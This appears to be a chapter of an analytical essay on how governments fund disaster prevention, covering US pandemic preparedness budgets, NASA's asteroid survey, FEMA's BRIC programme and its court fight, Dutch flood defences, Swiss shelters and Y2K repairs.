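President George W. Bush's plan of November 2005 was almost entirely preventive. A strain of bird flu had killed about 60 people in Asia but was not spreading easily between people. Bush asked for $7.1 billion in emergency money, including $2.8 billion to develop faster ways of making vaccine, $1.2 billion for vaccine against the Asian strain and $1 billion for antiviral drugs. Congress approved $3.8 billion that December and $2.3 billion the following June.

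This is the best American example of a legislature paying quickly for protection against a pandemic that had not begun. Hurricane Katrina had struck two months before Bush's request, and the government's poor response had embarrassed both him and Congress. His party controlled both chambers, and the plan was largely a list of things to buy. Any of these circumstances may have helped, but we can't tell from one case which mattered most.

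| Outbreak | Request | Asked ($ billion) | Voted ($ billion) | Final vote | Funding ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird flu | November 2005 | 7.1 | 6.1 | June 2006 | 86% |
| Ebola | November 2014 | 6.2 | 5.4 | December 2014 | 87% |
| Zika | February 2016 | 1.9 | 1.1 | September 2016 | 58% |

Interest in pandemic influenza had faded by February 2009, when senators cut about $870 million for it from an economic stimulus bill. A new strain appeared in April, and in June Congress provided up to $7.65 billion to fight it, nearly nine times the amount cut in February. Congress had also acted quickly for the 1976 swine flu campaign, though the expected epidemic did not occur.

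The Ebola request came after the first case was diagnosed in the United States in September 2014, and Congress acted on the request within six weeks. Most of the money was for the epidemic in West Africa and for American hospitals. But the law also gave the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency, about $600 million over five years to help other countries detect and contain future outbreaks. This was about a ninth of the total, and it passed as part of a bill that few members wanted to oppose. When the money ran out in 2019, Congress made a small part of the effort permanent by adding some funding for the same work to the CDC's regular budget.

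Congress can be slow to provide money even during a crisis, as it was with Zika, a virus that can cause severe birth defects. President Barack Obama asked for about $1.9 billion in February 2016, before the summer mosquito season. The parties argued over whether some of the money could go to clinics run by Planned Parenthood, which also provides abortions. While it waited, the administration kept the response going with $589 million from other accounts, most of it meant for Ebola. Congress approved $1.1 billion at the end of September, after the virus had spread in Florida.

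### The $65 billion plan

The size of a disaster does not determine how much a country spends on preventing the next one. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, and Congress spent about $4.6 trillion in response, but the United States did not start a very large programme to prevent another pandemic.

In September 2021, President Joe Biden's administration proposed a pandemic preparedness programme that would cost $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, including $24.2 billion for vaccines. It aimed to have a vaccine designed, tested and reviewed within 100 days of the discovery of a new threat. Officials compared its ambition with that of the Apollo moon programme. They wanted Congress to provide the first $15 billion to $20 billion through the Build Back Better bill, which also covered childcare, health care and climate change.

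Democrats needed the vote of every one of their senators, so they had to shrink the whole package to win over the doubters. The version the House passed in November 2021 provided about $10 billion for public health and pandemic preparedness, of which only about $3 billion was specifically for preparedness. In December Senator Joe Manchin announced that he would vote against the bill, mainly because of its overall cost and its effect on inflation. The smaller law that replaced it in August 2022 had no pandemic programme.

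In his March 2022 budget for fiscal 2023, Biden asked for even more: $88.2 billion over five years, with $81.7 billion for the health department and $6.5 billion for work abroad. He proposed it as mandatory spending, which would have spared the programme an annual fight over money. But mandatory spending required Congress to pass a new law first, as with Kennedy's shelter incentive programme, and it never did. In the following year's budget, Biden asked for $20 billion in mandatory money for the health department, which Congress did not provide either.

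Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act in December 2022 with support from both parties. The act reorganised parts of the government's pandemic work and authorised new programmes, but it provided far less money than Biden had wanted.

### Why COVID-19 did not bring a large programme

Public opinion doesn't support the common explanation of fatigue very well. By 2022 most Americans wanted to stop thinking about the pandemic, but respondents to a 2023 survey by Gilens and colleagues still clearly preferred prevention to relief. Members of Congress may have been tired of the subject too, though fatigue among legislators is harder to measure. Legislators may also have wrongly assumed that voters had lost interest, as many apparently did in 1962. Time magazine attributed that year's stalled shelter bill mainly to a widespread belief that the public no longer cared.

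Partisanship was an obstacle in 2021, because Democrats put the money in a bill that no Republican was going to support. But it could not have been the only obstacle, since Republicans helped write the PREVENT Pandemics Act a year later and still did not agree to spend tens of billions of dollars on preparedness.

Competition with other items best explains why preparedness funding shrank in Build Back Better. Nobody campaigned against pandemic preparedness. But when Democrats had to choose what to keep, millions of people would have noticed the loss of childcare and health insurance, while preparedness had only a small number of experts behind it. Birkland's theory would predict roughly this. Competition explains less about 2022 and 2023, when the request was in the president's own budget and did not depend on one huge bill.

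Republicans also objected that the government had not yet spent all its COVID-19 money. In March 2022 House leaders dropped $15.6 billion of further pandemic funding from a spending bill, after a dispute over whether to pay for it with unspent aid taken back from the states. The debt-limit law of 2023 then cancelled more than $25 billion of unused pandemic money. Members had a fair point that agencies should use what they had before asking for more. But most of the leftover money was meant for other things, such as testing and aid to state governments, and could not have paid for a ten-year vaccine programme unless Congress reassigned it.

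Timing probably mattered more than any of these. In 2014 the administration asked for money to prepare for future epidemics in the same bill as the Ebola response. During COVID-19, Congress passed six major relief laws before it received the $65 billion plan. The last of them, the $1.9 trillion American Rescue Plan of March 2021, provided plenty of money for vaccines, testing and public health workers, but little for future pandemics. If the plan had been ready six months earlier, the administration could have asked for $20 billion in that law, which would have added only about 1% to its cost. Congress might still have refused, but the Ebola precedent suggests that the money had a better chance there than in a separate request later.

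The long emergency also kept officials busy. When the plan came out in September 2021, the Delta variant was killing well over a thousand Americans a day, and the same health agencies and committees were responding to it. Kingdon's advice to prepare a proposal in advance is especially hard to follow when a crisis lasts two years.

### Pandemic money in late 2026

The most relevant part of the American budget is now the money that the health department spends on developing, buying and storing vaccines, drugs and equipment for emergencies. For fiscal 2027, the House bill provides $3.31 billion for this, according to the text quoted by Fleetwood, in *Congress Wants $3.3 Billion for Future Influenza Pandemic, Vaccines, Other Medical Countermeasures*, a post by an opponent of the spending. It divides the money as follows:

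- $1.06 billion for the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, which helps companies develop products for emergencies
- $880 million to buy products that have few other customers, such as treatments for anthrax
- $1.06 billion for the national stockpile
- $313 million for pandemic influenza

In the fiscal 2020 budget, the last that Congress passed before the pandemic, the same four items came to about $2.26 billion. Spending on them would therefore be about $1 billion a year higher, an increase of about 46%, but prices have risen by more than a quarter since then, so the real increase is much smaller. Biden's plan would have added $6.5 billion to $9.3 billion a year.

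Other parts of the budget are shrinking. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reported in *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research while cutting CDC* that the House bill would cut $237 million from the programme that prepares hospitals for emergencies. The CDC would get $184 million more for readiness and emerging threats but lose about $1 billion overall. A country with a fuller stockpile but less prepared hospitals may not be much safer, because it still needs people to give patients the drugs.

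*The President's 2027 Budget wants the destroy the CDC again* (Faust, 2026) describes President Donald Trump's second attempt to cut the health department deeply and reorganise it, after Congress rejected the first. In this dispute, Congress therefore favours more spending than the president does, the reverse of its position under Truman and Kennedy.

The State Department's global health security programme, which helps other countries stop outbreaks, received $615.6 million in fiscal 2026. Neither the president's 2027 request nor the House bill specifies a sum for it, according to KFF's *House Appropriations Committee Releases FY 2027 National Security, Department of State* (2026). The House bill leaves $957.6 million of global health money unassigned, and the programme might get some of that. The Senate version, published on 16 November 2026, increases funding for the Global Fund, which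 fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and keeps the rest of the department's global health money level, according to KFF's *Senate Committee on Appropriations Releases FY 2027 Department of State, Foreign Operations* (2026).

None of these bills is law yet, so the programmes are running on stopgap money.

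## Programmes required by law but left short of money

A preventive programme can shrink even after the US Congress has written it into law. Congress ordered NASA to find dangerous asteroids, but for years voted almost nothing for the search. It created a public health fund, then used much of the money to pay for other laws. It also funded a large FEMA programme to help towns prepare for disasters, but the Trump administration cancelled it.

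### An order to find asteroids

A law passed in December 2005 gave NASA 15 years to find 90% of the asteroids and comets at least 140 metres across whose orbits bring them close to Earth's, known as near-Earth objects. One that size could devastate a region. Scientists estimate there are about 25,000 that large, according to Universe Today's *The Asteroid Hunter*, so NASA had to find about 22,500 by the end of 2020.

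The law authorised the search but did not fund it, and NASA told Congress in 2007 that it could not afford to start a new search programme. In 2010 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, noted that the administration had not requested new money for the search and Congress had not provided any. NASA was then spending about $4 million a year on it. A funding ratio cannot show this kind of failure, because hardly any money had been requested.

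Spending reached about $40 million in fiscal 2014, the year after a meteor exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people. Most of the money went to telescopes on the ground. These detect reflected sunlight, so they easily miss dark asteroids, and they can't search the sky near the Sun. A space telescope that detects heat can find dark asteroids and search near the Sun.

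Scientists first proposed such a telescope to NASA in about 2005. They had to enter it in a competition for science missions, where a survey to protect the public was never likely to rank highest as science. NASA turned it down for the last time in January 2017, choosing two missions to study asteroids up close. In 2019, after an expert panel advised against making the telescope compete with science missions, NASA finally agreed to build it, now under the name NEO Surveyor, for planetary defence.

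NASA had expected to launch the NEO Surveyor telescope by 2025, according to Freethink's *World's first asteroid-hunting spacecraft to launch in 2028*. But for fiscal 2023 the Biden administration requested only about $40 million for it, compared with about $143 million the year before, because other planetary missions had become more expensive. Space Odyssey Hub's *NEO Surveyor* puts the cut at about 75% of the planned sum and places it in the fiscal 2024 budget. That year can't be right, because NASA had already delayed the launch in 2022.

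Congress voted $90 million, so the funding ratio for that year was about 225%. The telescope's launch still slipped from 2026 to June 2028, and its expected cost rose from at most $600 million to $1.2 billion (Gizmodo, *NASA's Next Asteroid-Hunting Telescope Will Launch Later and Cost More Than Expected*). NASA formally committed to that date and cost in December 2022. It very rarely cancels a project after that point, according to *NEO Surveyor is confirmed* (Dreier 2022), a post for the Planetary Society, which had campaigned for the telescope.

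The telescope is now ahead of the 2022 schedule. By May 2026 it was in integration and testing, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026), and it could launch as early as September 2027.

### What the delay cost

The delay's share of the extra $600 million is hard to determine because early estimates, like the one from 2019, are often too low. Overall prices rose by about 15% between 2019 and 2022, which would add $90 million to a $600 million project. NASA also had to keep a team of engineers and contractors together for longer. If that cost $50 million to $100 million a year, a delay from 2025 to 2028 would add $150 million to $300 million. On these assumptions, delay and inflation together account for 40% to 65% of the increase. Even the low end, $240 million, is more than twice the roughly $100 million that the administration cut from its request in 2022.

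The effect on the search is easier to estimate. When the deadline passed at the end of 2020, NASA and its partners had found roughly 40% of the objects, and they have still found fewer than half. The telescope should bring the total to 90% within ten years of launch, according to doc.surf's *NEO Surveyor*. If it launches on time, NASA will meet the target set in 2005 in about 2037, about 17 years late. To meet the deadline, the telescope would have had to launch in about 2010.

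If the share is now 45%, reaching 90% in ten years means finding 4.5% of all the objects each year, or about 1,125. Existing telescopes have been finding about 500 a year, or 2%. Each year of delay therefore leaves the catalogue about 2.5 percentage points behind where it would have been, and the slip of at least two years since 2019 has left it 5 points behind, or about 1,250 objects. The true figure may be lower, because the new Rubin Observatory in Chile should speed up the search from the ground.

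An asteroid of this size hits Earth about once every 20,000 years, so the chance of an impact between 2020 and 2037 is under 1 in 1,000. The delay will very probably harm nobody, but the hazard was just as rare in 2005, when Congress decided the search was worth doing within 15 years.

### A health fund that paid for other things

In the Affordable Care Act of March 2010, President Obama's health insurance law, Congress tried to avoid the problem NASA had. The act created the Prevention and Public Health Fund to pay for vaccination, anti-smoking campaigns, laboratories that detect outbreaks, and similar work. The money was mandatory, so it would arrive every year even if Congress did nothing. The fund was to start at $500 million in fiscal 2010, grow to $2 billion a year by 2015, and stay there permanently.

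The annual budget of the US Prevention and Public Health Fund never reached $2 billion in its first decade. In February 2012 Congress cut $6.25 billion from the fund over the next nine years to help pay for postponing a cut in Medicare's fees to doctors. In December 2016 it took another $3.5 billion, mainly to help pay for medical research. Congress made further cuts in late 2017 and early 2018, partly to keep children's health insurance and community health centres running.

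| Fiscal years | Planned in 2010 ($ million) | After the later laws ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–12, total | 2,250 | 2,250 |
| 2013 | 1,250 | 1,000 |
| 2014 | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| 2015–17, each year | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 2018–19, each year | 2,000 | 900 |
| Ten-year total | 15,000 | 9,050 |

The fund therefore got about 60% of the planned money over ten years, or slightly less after the automatic budget cuts that began in 2013. The 2018 law put off the full $2 billion until fiscal 2028, 13 years later than planned.

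Mandatory funding has its own risk, because under the scoring rules, cancelling future mandatory spending counts as a saving that can pay for something else in the same bill. A fund promised $2 billion a year indefinitely was a convenient source of such savings. In 2012 Congress could cancel money promised for 2019 without closing any existing programme. Supporters of the health law used the fund this way as well as opponents. Obama proposed taking $3.5 billion from it in September 2011, and he signed the 2012 law that cut it.

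Some of the remaining money also went to other purposes. In fiscal 2013 the health department spent about $454 million of it, nearly half of that year's total, on helping people sign up for health insurance. Republicans had called it a slush fund because the department could choose how to spend it without asking Congress, and in this case their criticism had some merit. From fiscal 2014 Congress decided the uses itself, but the appropriators put much of the money into vaccination grants and other CDC programmes that the regular budget had been paying for. This kept useful programmes going, but often did not increase total spending on prevention.

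A ring-fenced fund, such as the Dutch Delta Fund for flood protection, is meant to make this kind of diversion harder. The American fund had a list of purposes and a schedule, but a majority in Congress could change both whenever it needed money.

### How the law funds BRIC

Congress took a different approach with Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC), FEMA's main programme for reducing damage before a disaster, by tying its funding to disaster relief. Under the Disaster Recovery Reform Act, which President Trump signed in 2018, the president may set aside money from the Disaster Relief Fund after each major disaster declaration. The amount equals 6% of the estimated federal aid under certain sections of disaster law. If that aid comes to $20 billion, the set-aside is $1.2 billion.

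The formula at least gives prevention a share of the money Congress approves most readily. COVID-19 brought in a large amount because it led to major disaster declarations across the country. The 2021 infrastructure law then added $1 billion over five years. But the word "may" lets an administration set aside nothing, and the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC)* (2026) found no new set-aside after March 2025.

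FEMA ran four rounds of grants, for fiscal years 2020 to 2023. States and towns wanted far more money than it had to offer, and very little of the money had reached them when the programme stopped.

| Stage | Amount | Share of the sum requested |
|---|---|---|
| Requested by states and towns | $15.7 billion | 100% |
| Offered by FEMA | $4.8 billion | 31% |
| Selected for projects | $4.6 billion | 30% |
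| Legally committed by March 2026 | $1.0 billion | 6% |
| Paid out by March 2025 | $62 million | 0.4% |

The last figure comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), as reported in Bureaucracy Times' *GAO Measured the Delay; A Judge Had Already Called It Illegal* (2026). GAO also counted $2.5 billion of awards by March 2025, which seems to contradict the $1.0 billion in the table. Both counts include about 1,240 projects, so GAO probably included money for later phases that FEMA had not yet committed.

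FEMA repays communities after they have done the work, so some lag is normal. But five years after the programme began, they had finished and closed out only 37 projects. FEMA usually took seven to nine months just to review an application and award the money.

### The cancellation and the lawsuit

FEMA offered another $750 million in January 2025, withdrew the offer in February, and announced on 4 April that it was ending BRIC. It would return about $882 million of infrastructure money to the Treasury or leave it for Congress to reassign. Projects under construction could continue, but fully funded projects where construction had not started would end. In May, FEMA told the House Appropriations Committee that it had made money set aside for BRIC available within the Disaster Relief Fund, in effect moving it from prevention back to relief.

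FEMA called BRIC "wasteful and ineffective". It later said the programme had become too bureaucratic and too concerned with climate change under President Biden, according to CBS News' *FEMA resumes disaster mitigation program following judge's order* (2026). The administration also thinks states should do more for themselves. Texas Public Radio's *FEMA won’t help Texans after July 2026 floods* (2026) reported that Texas pays only $37 million, or 2%, of its $1.9 billion emergency response budget for 2027, and the federal government pays the rest. A state that pays so small a share has a weak incentive to prevent disaster damage.

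According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, critics at a congressional hearing replied that many states lack the money or staff to manage large disasters alone, and that poorer and rural places would suffer most. Chris Currie, who leads GAO's work on homeland security, said that FEMA had decided "pretty haphazardly" and with little rationale. CBS News found that two-thirds of the counties that lost money in the cancellation had voted for Trump in 2024.

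The administration was right that BRIC was slow, but that was a reason to speed up reviews, as GAO recommended and FEMA has since agreed to do. Cancelling hundreds of approved projects made the wait longer. The argument about states is more serious, but it would justify a gradual change, with enough notice for states to budget for it, rather than stopping work that towns had already spent years planning.

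Twenty states, the District of Columbia, and the governors of Pennsylvania and Kentucky sued in July 2025. The government then told the court it had not ended the programme. In August Judge Richard Stearns barred FEMA from spending BRIC money on anything else while the case continued, and on 11 December he ruled the termination unlawful. According to Mother Jones' *Federal program that helps cities prep for disaster stays frozen* (2026), Stearns read the law as entitling the states to "a certain measure of funding" for mitigation each year, despite the discretion the administration claimed.

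FEMA did little for the next two months, and the states went back to court. On 6 March 2026 Stearns gave the agency 21 days to offer new grants. On 25 March it offered $1 billion for fiscal 2024 and 2025 combined. FEMA attributed the long delay to a "methodical evaluation of the program" in a statement quoted by WHQR's *After multiple court orders, FEMA says it plans to reinstate climate resiliency* (2026). The new version of the program concentrates on construction projects that are ready to start and gives states more of the work. Towns that had applied to the withdrawn round had to apply again.

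The judge could order FEMA to run the programme, but the ruling did not require it to award any particular grant. Applications for the new round closed in July. By autumn, about 700 older applications, worth $2.2 billion, were still waiting. On 21 October FEMA announced $896 million for more than 620 projects and assistance programmes, most of it to repair damage from past disasters. According to FEMA (2026), BRIC's share was $2.7 million, or 0.3% of the package and about 0.1% of the value of the backlog.

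Cameron Hamilton cancelled BRIC while acting head of FEMA, and lost that job weeks later after telling Congress that the agency should not be abolished. Hamilton has since returned as administrator, and said in October that states must keep enough money in reserve to begin their own recovery after a disaster.

FEMA similarly interrupted its separate grants for homes and other buildings that flood repeatedly. It withdrew a $600 million offer in February 2025 and made no new offer until October 2026, when it offered $400 million.

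### What happened to the projects

Waiting has made many projects more expensive. Currie told CBS News, in *FEMA backlog causes delays in Southern California infrastructure projects*, that many could not continue because they would now cost twice as much. Some communities in California have given up on theirs. San Bernardino County is still waiting for money for a $15 million flood-control project, but it allowed for five years of rising costs when it applied.

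The borough of Highlands, New Jersey, had a $12 million flood control plan. After the cancellation, its mayor, Carolyn Broullon, began considering which parts to build first if the town had to do the work piecemeal, according to NJ Spotlight News' *Will NJ towns get disputed federal funds to prep for weather disasters?* (2025). Piecemeal work makes sense for storm drains, since a larger drain helps the street it serves even if the town never replaces the others, but half a sea wall may do nothing because the water can go round the end.

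Orange County, California, has the same problem, but between phases of a project rather than between places. BRIC has paid for the first phase of a raised bank and planted dunes at Capistrano Beach. That phase will be useful only if the second, construction, goes ahead, and the county is waiting for about $9.4 million to build the bank and dunes.

### What part of the money buys

Part of the money for surveys, training or stockpiles buys part of the protection. Other programmes protect little until they are complete, such as a levee around a town or a space telescope, which can't find anything until it is launched.

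The shelter plan that the Senate considered in September 1951 could be carried out in parts, and the cheapest places came first. The table compares it with a ring of levees, where any gap lets in the flood.

| Share of money granted | Share of shelter places | Protection from the levee |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | None |
| 25% | 50% | None |
| 50% | 67% | None |
| 90% | 93% | None |
| 100% | 100% | Full |

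If a committee granted half the shelter money, it would buy two-thirds of the places. If it granted 90% of the levee money, the levee would be unfinished and the town would still flood. So a funding ratio of 50% can mean a modest loss or a total one, and we can't tell which from the ratio alone.

Splitting money evenly between programmes can therefore be the worst choice. Suppose a committee has $100 million for two programmes that each need $100 million. A complete levee would prevent $300 million of expected losses, but a half-funded one would prevent none. A full training programme would prevent $150 million, and partial funding would prevent a proportional share. An even split would therefore prevent only $75 million of losses, less than fully funding either programme. Yet it is the easiest compromise to defend, because both programmes get something.

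Delay also reduces the savings from the levee more than those from the training. Suppose each programme would prevent $10 million of losses a year once complete. If the committee paid for everything in the first year, each would save $90 million over the following nine. If it instead paid in ten equal yearly instalments, the training would still save $45 million by the end of the tenth year, because each instalment would start working the year after it was paid, but the levee would save nothing.

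Engineers can sometimes make an indivisible project more divisible by changing the design. A levee half as high, with equally steep sides, needs about a quarter as much earth and would still keep out smaller floods. That is much better than building half the length at full height, but the town has to choose the lower design before construction starts. Asteroid searches are also partly divisible. Telescopes on the ground found thousands of objects on small budgets while NEO Surveyor, which cannot find any until it launches, was short of money.

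Paying by instalments also creates a risk that the money will stop. Suppose a levee needs ten yearly instalments and, after the first, there is a 10% chance each year that a new committee chair or president ends the funding for good. The chance of finishing is then 0.9 to the ninth power, or about 39%. The training programme would keep some of its value whenever the money stopped, as long as people remembered what they had learned. Congress mostly pays for NASA's telescopes one year at a time, so NEO Surveyor will face this risk again in the fiscal 2027 bills, less than a year before its earliest launch date.

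## Preventive programmes that were paid for at scale

The Netherlands has funded its dikes for more than 70 years, even though a ring of dikes protects nobody until it is finished. Switzerland has built enough shelters for nearly its whole population. The US Congress gave little money for fallout shelters, but it approved slightly more than the president requested to repair government computers before the year 2000.

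### Dutch flood defence

On the night of 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm broke dikes across the southwest of the Netherlands and killed 1,836 people. Engineers had warned before the Second World War that many of the dikes were too low, but little had been done. Three weeks after the flood, the government appointed a committee of experts. In 1958 parliament passed the Delta Act, a plan to close most of the sea inlets in the southwest and raise dikes elsewhere. Engineers finished the last large barrier in 1997.

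The committee also had to decide how safe the dikes should be. Its mathematicians treated raising a dike as an investment. Each extra metre costs roughly as much as the last but prevents less damage, because the metres below it have already made a flood unlikely. As an invented example, suppose a flood would cost €20 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, and each extra metre of dike costs €400 million and makes a flood ten times less likely. At a 2% discount rate, the first extra metre prevents expected damage worth €900 million and the second only €90 million, so the government should build one metre and accept a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000. For the most populated part of the country, the committee recommended dikes that could hold back a water level expected once in 10,000 years.

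The Dutch parliament later put flood safety standards into law. The Delta Programme, the government's plan for flood protection and water supply, aims to limit everyone's yearly risk of dying in a flood to at most 1 in 100,000 by 2050.

A legal standard makes it harder for politicians to argue that strengthening dikes is unnecessary, because inspectors can check each dike against the standard and list the ones that fail. Politicians can still argue about how fast to work through the list. In 2014 the Dutch government thought that about 1,500 kilometres of flood defences needed strengthening. By 2023 the list had grown to about 2,000 kilometres, according to NL Times' *Netherlands needs up to €33 billion to shore up flood defenses* (2023). The government had set aside €12.6 billion for the work until 2050, but the ministry expected it to cost between €15.7 billion and €32.9 billion.

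Most of the national money for flood protection in the Netherlands comes from the Delta Fund. A law that took effect in 2012 reserves the fund for flood protection and fresh water. By then the country had gone almost 60 years without a flood like the one in 1953, although high rivers had forced about 250,000 people from their homes in 1995. The ministry pays for half of each dike upgrade, and the regional water authorities, which raise their own taxes, pay for the other half. The Delta Programme sets out projects in detail for six years and in outline for the next six, and includes an outlook to 2050. An official called the delta commissioner publishes an opinion on whether the fund is large enough, as in the Delta Programme (2024).

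In recent estimates, the Dutch Delta Fund falls short of the cost of its planned work. An older Delta Programme estimate put the money available until 2050 at €27.4 billion, or 89% of the €30.8 billion needed. The Delta Programme for 2026 gives a gap of €9 billion. It lists a budget of €38 billion and costs of €29 billion, but the two figures are evidently swapped, so the fund would cover about 76% of the costs. The main reason for the gap is that more dikes need work than planners had thought.

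The government can also leave a ring-fenced fund short without diverting its money to other uses. According to a budget document published by Rijksfinanciën, the Dutch public finance site, the government had withheld the fund's compensation for rising prices and moved some of its cash to later years. That left too little for the work already planned, and the government had to bring forward about €225 million from 2027 to 2026.

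In September 2026 the delta commissioner, Co Verdaas, gave the government a six-yearly review of the programme, and the infrastructure ministry said that carrying on as before was not an option. The Netherlands spends just over €11 billion a year, or about 1% of GDP, on flood defences, fresh water and adapting to the climate, and Verdaas wants at least 2%, DutchNews (2026) reported. Modernising one pumping complex, at IJmuiden, will cost between €1.4 billion and €2.3 billion, according to IamExpat's *22bn euros is bare minimum for Dutch flood safety, report warns*. The Dutch system is still underfunded, but a shortfall of a quarter, which an official announces decades before the money runs out, is much milder than anything American civil defence went through.

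### Swiss shelters

Switzerland avoided most of the budget argument over nuclear shelters by making builders pay for them. Under a 1963 law, anyone who built a new house had to include a shelter or contribute to a public one. Each of the country's 9 million residents, including foreigners and refugees, is now guaranteed a place, according to Reuters' *Switzerland plans revamp of Cold War-era nuclear bunker network* (2024).

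The Swiss defence ministry (DDPS) explains how developers pay for shelters in *Modification de l’ordonnance sur la protection civile (ouvrages de protection)* (2025). Where an area is short of shelter places, the developer of a large residential building has to build a shelter. Other developers pay a contribution to the canton (the regional government), which uses it to build public shelters and renovate old ones. They pay even if the area already has enough places, because otherwise some would avoid the cost just by building later.

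A shelter costs an average of 1,400 francs more per place than an ordinary cellar, so places for 9 million people would cost an extra 12.6 billion francs. Very little of this would appear in the federal budget. A family of four would pay 5,600 francs once, as part of the price of a new home, so parliament would never need to vote on the spending. The federal government pays mainly for command posts and for the posts where civil protection teams wait for orders. About 200 of these need renovation over the next 15 years, at a total cost of 220 million francs.

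Such a mandate adds shelters only as fast as people build houses, but it doesn't depend on anyone's continued enthusiasm. It works much less well for maintenance. The concrete lasts 80 to 100 years, but ventilators and filters last only about 40, so many Cold War shelters now need new equipment. According to Swissinfo, officials at one stage wanted to give up private shelters with fewer than seven places, because nobody makes their ventilators any more and refitting them would cost more than it was worth.

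Paying the contribution had also become much cheaper than building a shelter, because since 2012 cantons could charge no more than 800 francs per place. Many charged less than that and sometimes spent the money on other things, although they knew the old shelters would need renovating. At the end of 2022 the cantons held about 880 million francs. That would pay for roughly 630,000 new places, but much of it will have to go on repairs. Several cantons doubt that it will be enough, and most refuse to make up any shortfall.

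Officials revised their plans after Russia invaded Ukraine, and new rules took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Federal Office for Civil Protection (2025). The contribution is now 1,400 francs. The duty to build or pay also covers extensions and conversions that add living space, and cantons can order shelters in smaller buildings where there are too few places. The Swiss homeowners' association had asked for a contribution of 465 to 930 francs, but it did not dispute that owners should pay.

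Nobody knows how well the shelters would work, because Switzerland has not been at war. Experience in Ukraine already shows a weakness of shelters near people's homes, since daily life continues between air attacks and people are often far from home when the sirens sound. The Federal Office for Civil Protection plans to maintain the existing shelters first and then develop other kinds of protection.

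### The year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have read 1 January 2000 as 1 January 1900. People feared that banks, power stations and air traffic control would fail at the same time. On 2 September 1998 President Bill Clinton (1998) asked Congress for $3.25 billion in emergency money to repair government systems. Seven weeks later Congress voted $3.35 billion, or 103% of his request.

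The money was part of a supplemental appropriation of more than $20 billion. Nearly all of the supplemental was designated as emergency spending and so needed no offsetting cuts, although some members wanted them, according to *Appropriations Supplemental for FY1999*. Of the computer money, $1.1 billion went to defence and $2.25 billion into a reserve for civilian agencies. Jacob Lew, then director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), explained to Congress how OMB ran the reserve (*Statement of Jacob J. Lew*, 1999). An agency could apply when it found a new problem. OMB checked that the agency had not foreseen the expense and could not fit it into its regular budget, and Congress had 15 days to review each release before the agency got the money.

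Congress was more patient with the vague request for Year 2000 computer repairs than it had been in 1951, when a vague request ruined civil defence. The estimated cost to the federal government rose from $2.3 billion in February 1997 to $8.7 billion in May 1999, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (1999). Lew explained that officials had at first thought mainly of large old computers, and had then found the same fault in desktop machines, telephone equipment and chips inside other devices. The government eventually spent about $8.5 billion. The emergency money covered roughly two-fifths of this, and agencies found the rest in their ordinary budgets.

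Congress also watched the work closely. Its committees held more than 100 hearings in four years, and one House subcommittee publicly graded each agency. In May 1997 only 21% of the most important federal systems were ready. By December 1999 the figure was 99.9%, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). The Treasury Department said it could not have repaired some of its critical systems in time without the emergency money.

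Even so, the Senate came close to using part of the reserve to pay for a disaster elsewhere. In spring 1999, seven months before the deadline, it was considering $2.4 billion of hurricane relief for Central America, and Senator Phil Gramm proposed an across-the-board cut in emergency funds to help pay for it. John Koskinen, who led the president's year 2000 council, warned that agencies would have to return money they had already been promised, according to Route Fifty's *Koskinen* (1999). The Senate's version would have taken $972 million from the civilian reserve, as Route Fifty's *GAO* (1999) reported. That was more than two-fifths of the reserve. Lew's figures for June show the reserve still intact, so the cut apparently failed.

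Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. A Pentagon system for processing satellite intelligence failed and did not fully recover until 3 January. A warning system for dangerous winds stopped at eight sites for about two hours. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, received at least 50,475 claims dated 1900 or 2099.

People still disagree about whether the Y2K repairs prevented a disaster or there was never going to be one. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) argues that most of the money was wasted. Italy did little until 1999 and then worked only on critical systems, yet it had no serious failures. Many small businesses everywhere did nothing in advance and fixed problems as they appeared. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year in 1999, and consultants had predicted that 35% of all failures would happen that year. No critical system failed, so there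 was little reason to expect many failures in 2000.

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem disagreed, and thought the spending was justified because the risks of doing nothing had been too great. In *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), it suggested that countries that started late had depended less on computers and had borrowed American tools and experience. Quiggin answers that Italy had many computers, and that if borrowing worked so well, other countries should have borrowed too.

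The committee's own evidence also supports Quiggin's case. Experts had expected 2% to 3% of chips inside other equipment to fail, but tests in late 1999 put the rate at 0.001%. Checking lifts and switchboards one by one was probably a poor use of money, but repairing the systems that pay pensions and guide aircraft was probably worthwhile, since a few days of failure could have cost more than the repairs. Quiggin points out that neither the Australian nor the American government compared the costs and benefits properly, so the amount of waste is unknown.

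Quiggin's explanation for the Y2K spending may matter more than whether the spending was justified. Officials who recommended waiting stood to gain little if nothing happened and would be blamed if anything did, while those who recommended repairs were safe either way, because a quiet New Year could be counted as success. The fixed date also meant that any failure would come while the people making the decision were still in office. For most rare disasters the incentives are reversed, since an official who saves money on a levee will probably have retired before a flood occurs.

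### Soviet nuclear weapons

In 1991 the Soviet Union was collapsing, and nobody was sure who would control its roughly 30,000 nuclear weapons. Sam Nunn and Les Aspin, who chaired the Senate and House Armed Services Committees, added a $1 billion aid package to that year's defence bill. It would have paid for food and medicine as well as for dismantling weapons, but they had to withdraw it in November.

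The package met opposition even though it was only about a third of 1% of the $291 billion bill. Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon’s Bill* describes several reasons. The economy was weak, and a Democrat had just won an upset Senate election in Pennsylvania by saying that the government should look after Americans first. President George H. W. Bush had "no objection" to the plan but would not support it. Nunn said that colleagues in both parties had privately agreed it was necessary but told him their constituents wanted the money spent at home. Nunn and Aspin had also added the package late, during negotiations between the two chambers, so few members had any stake in it.

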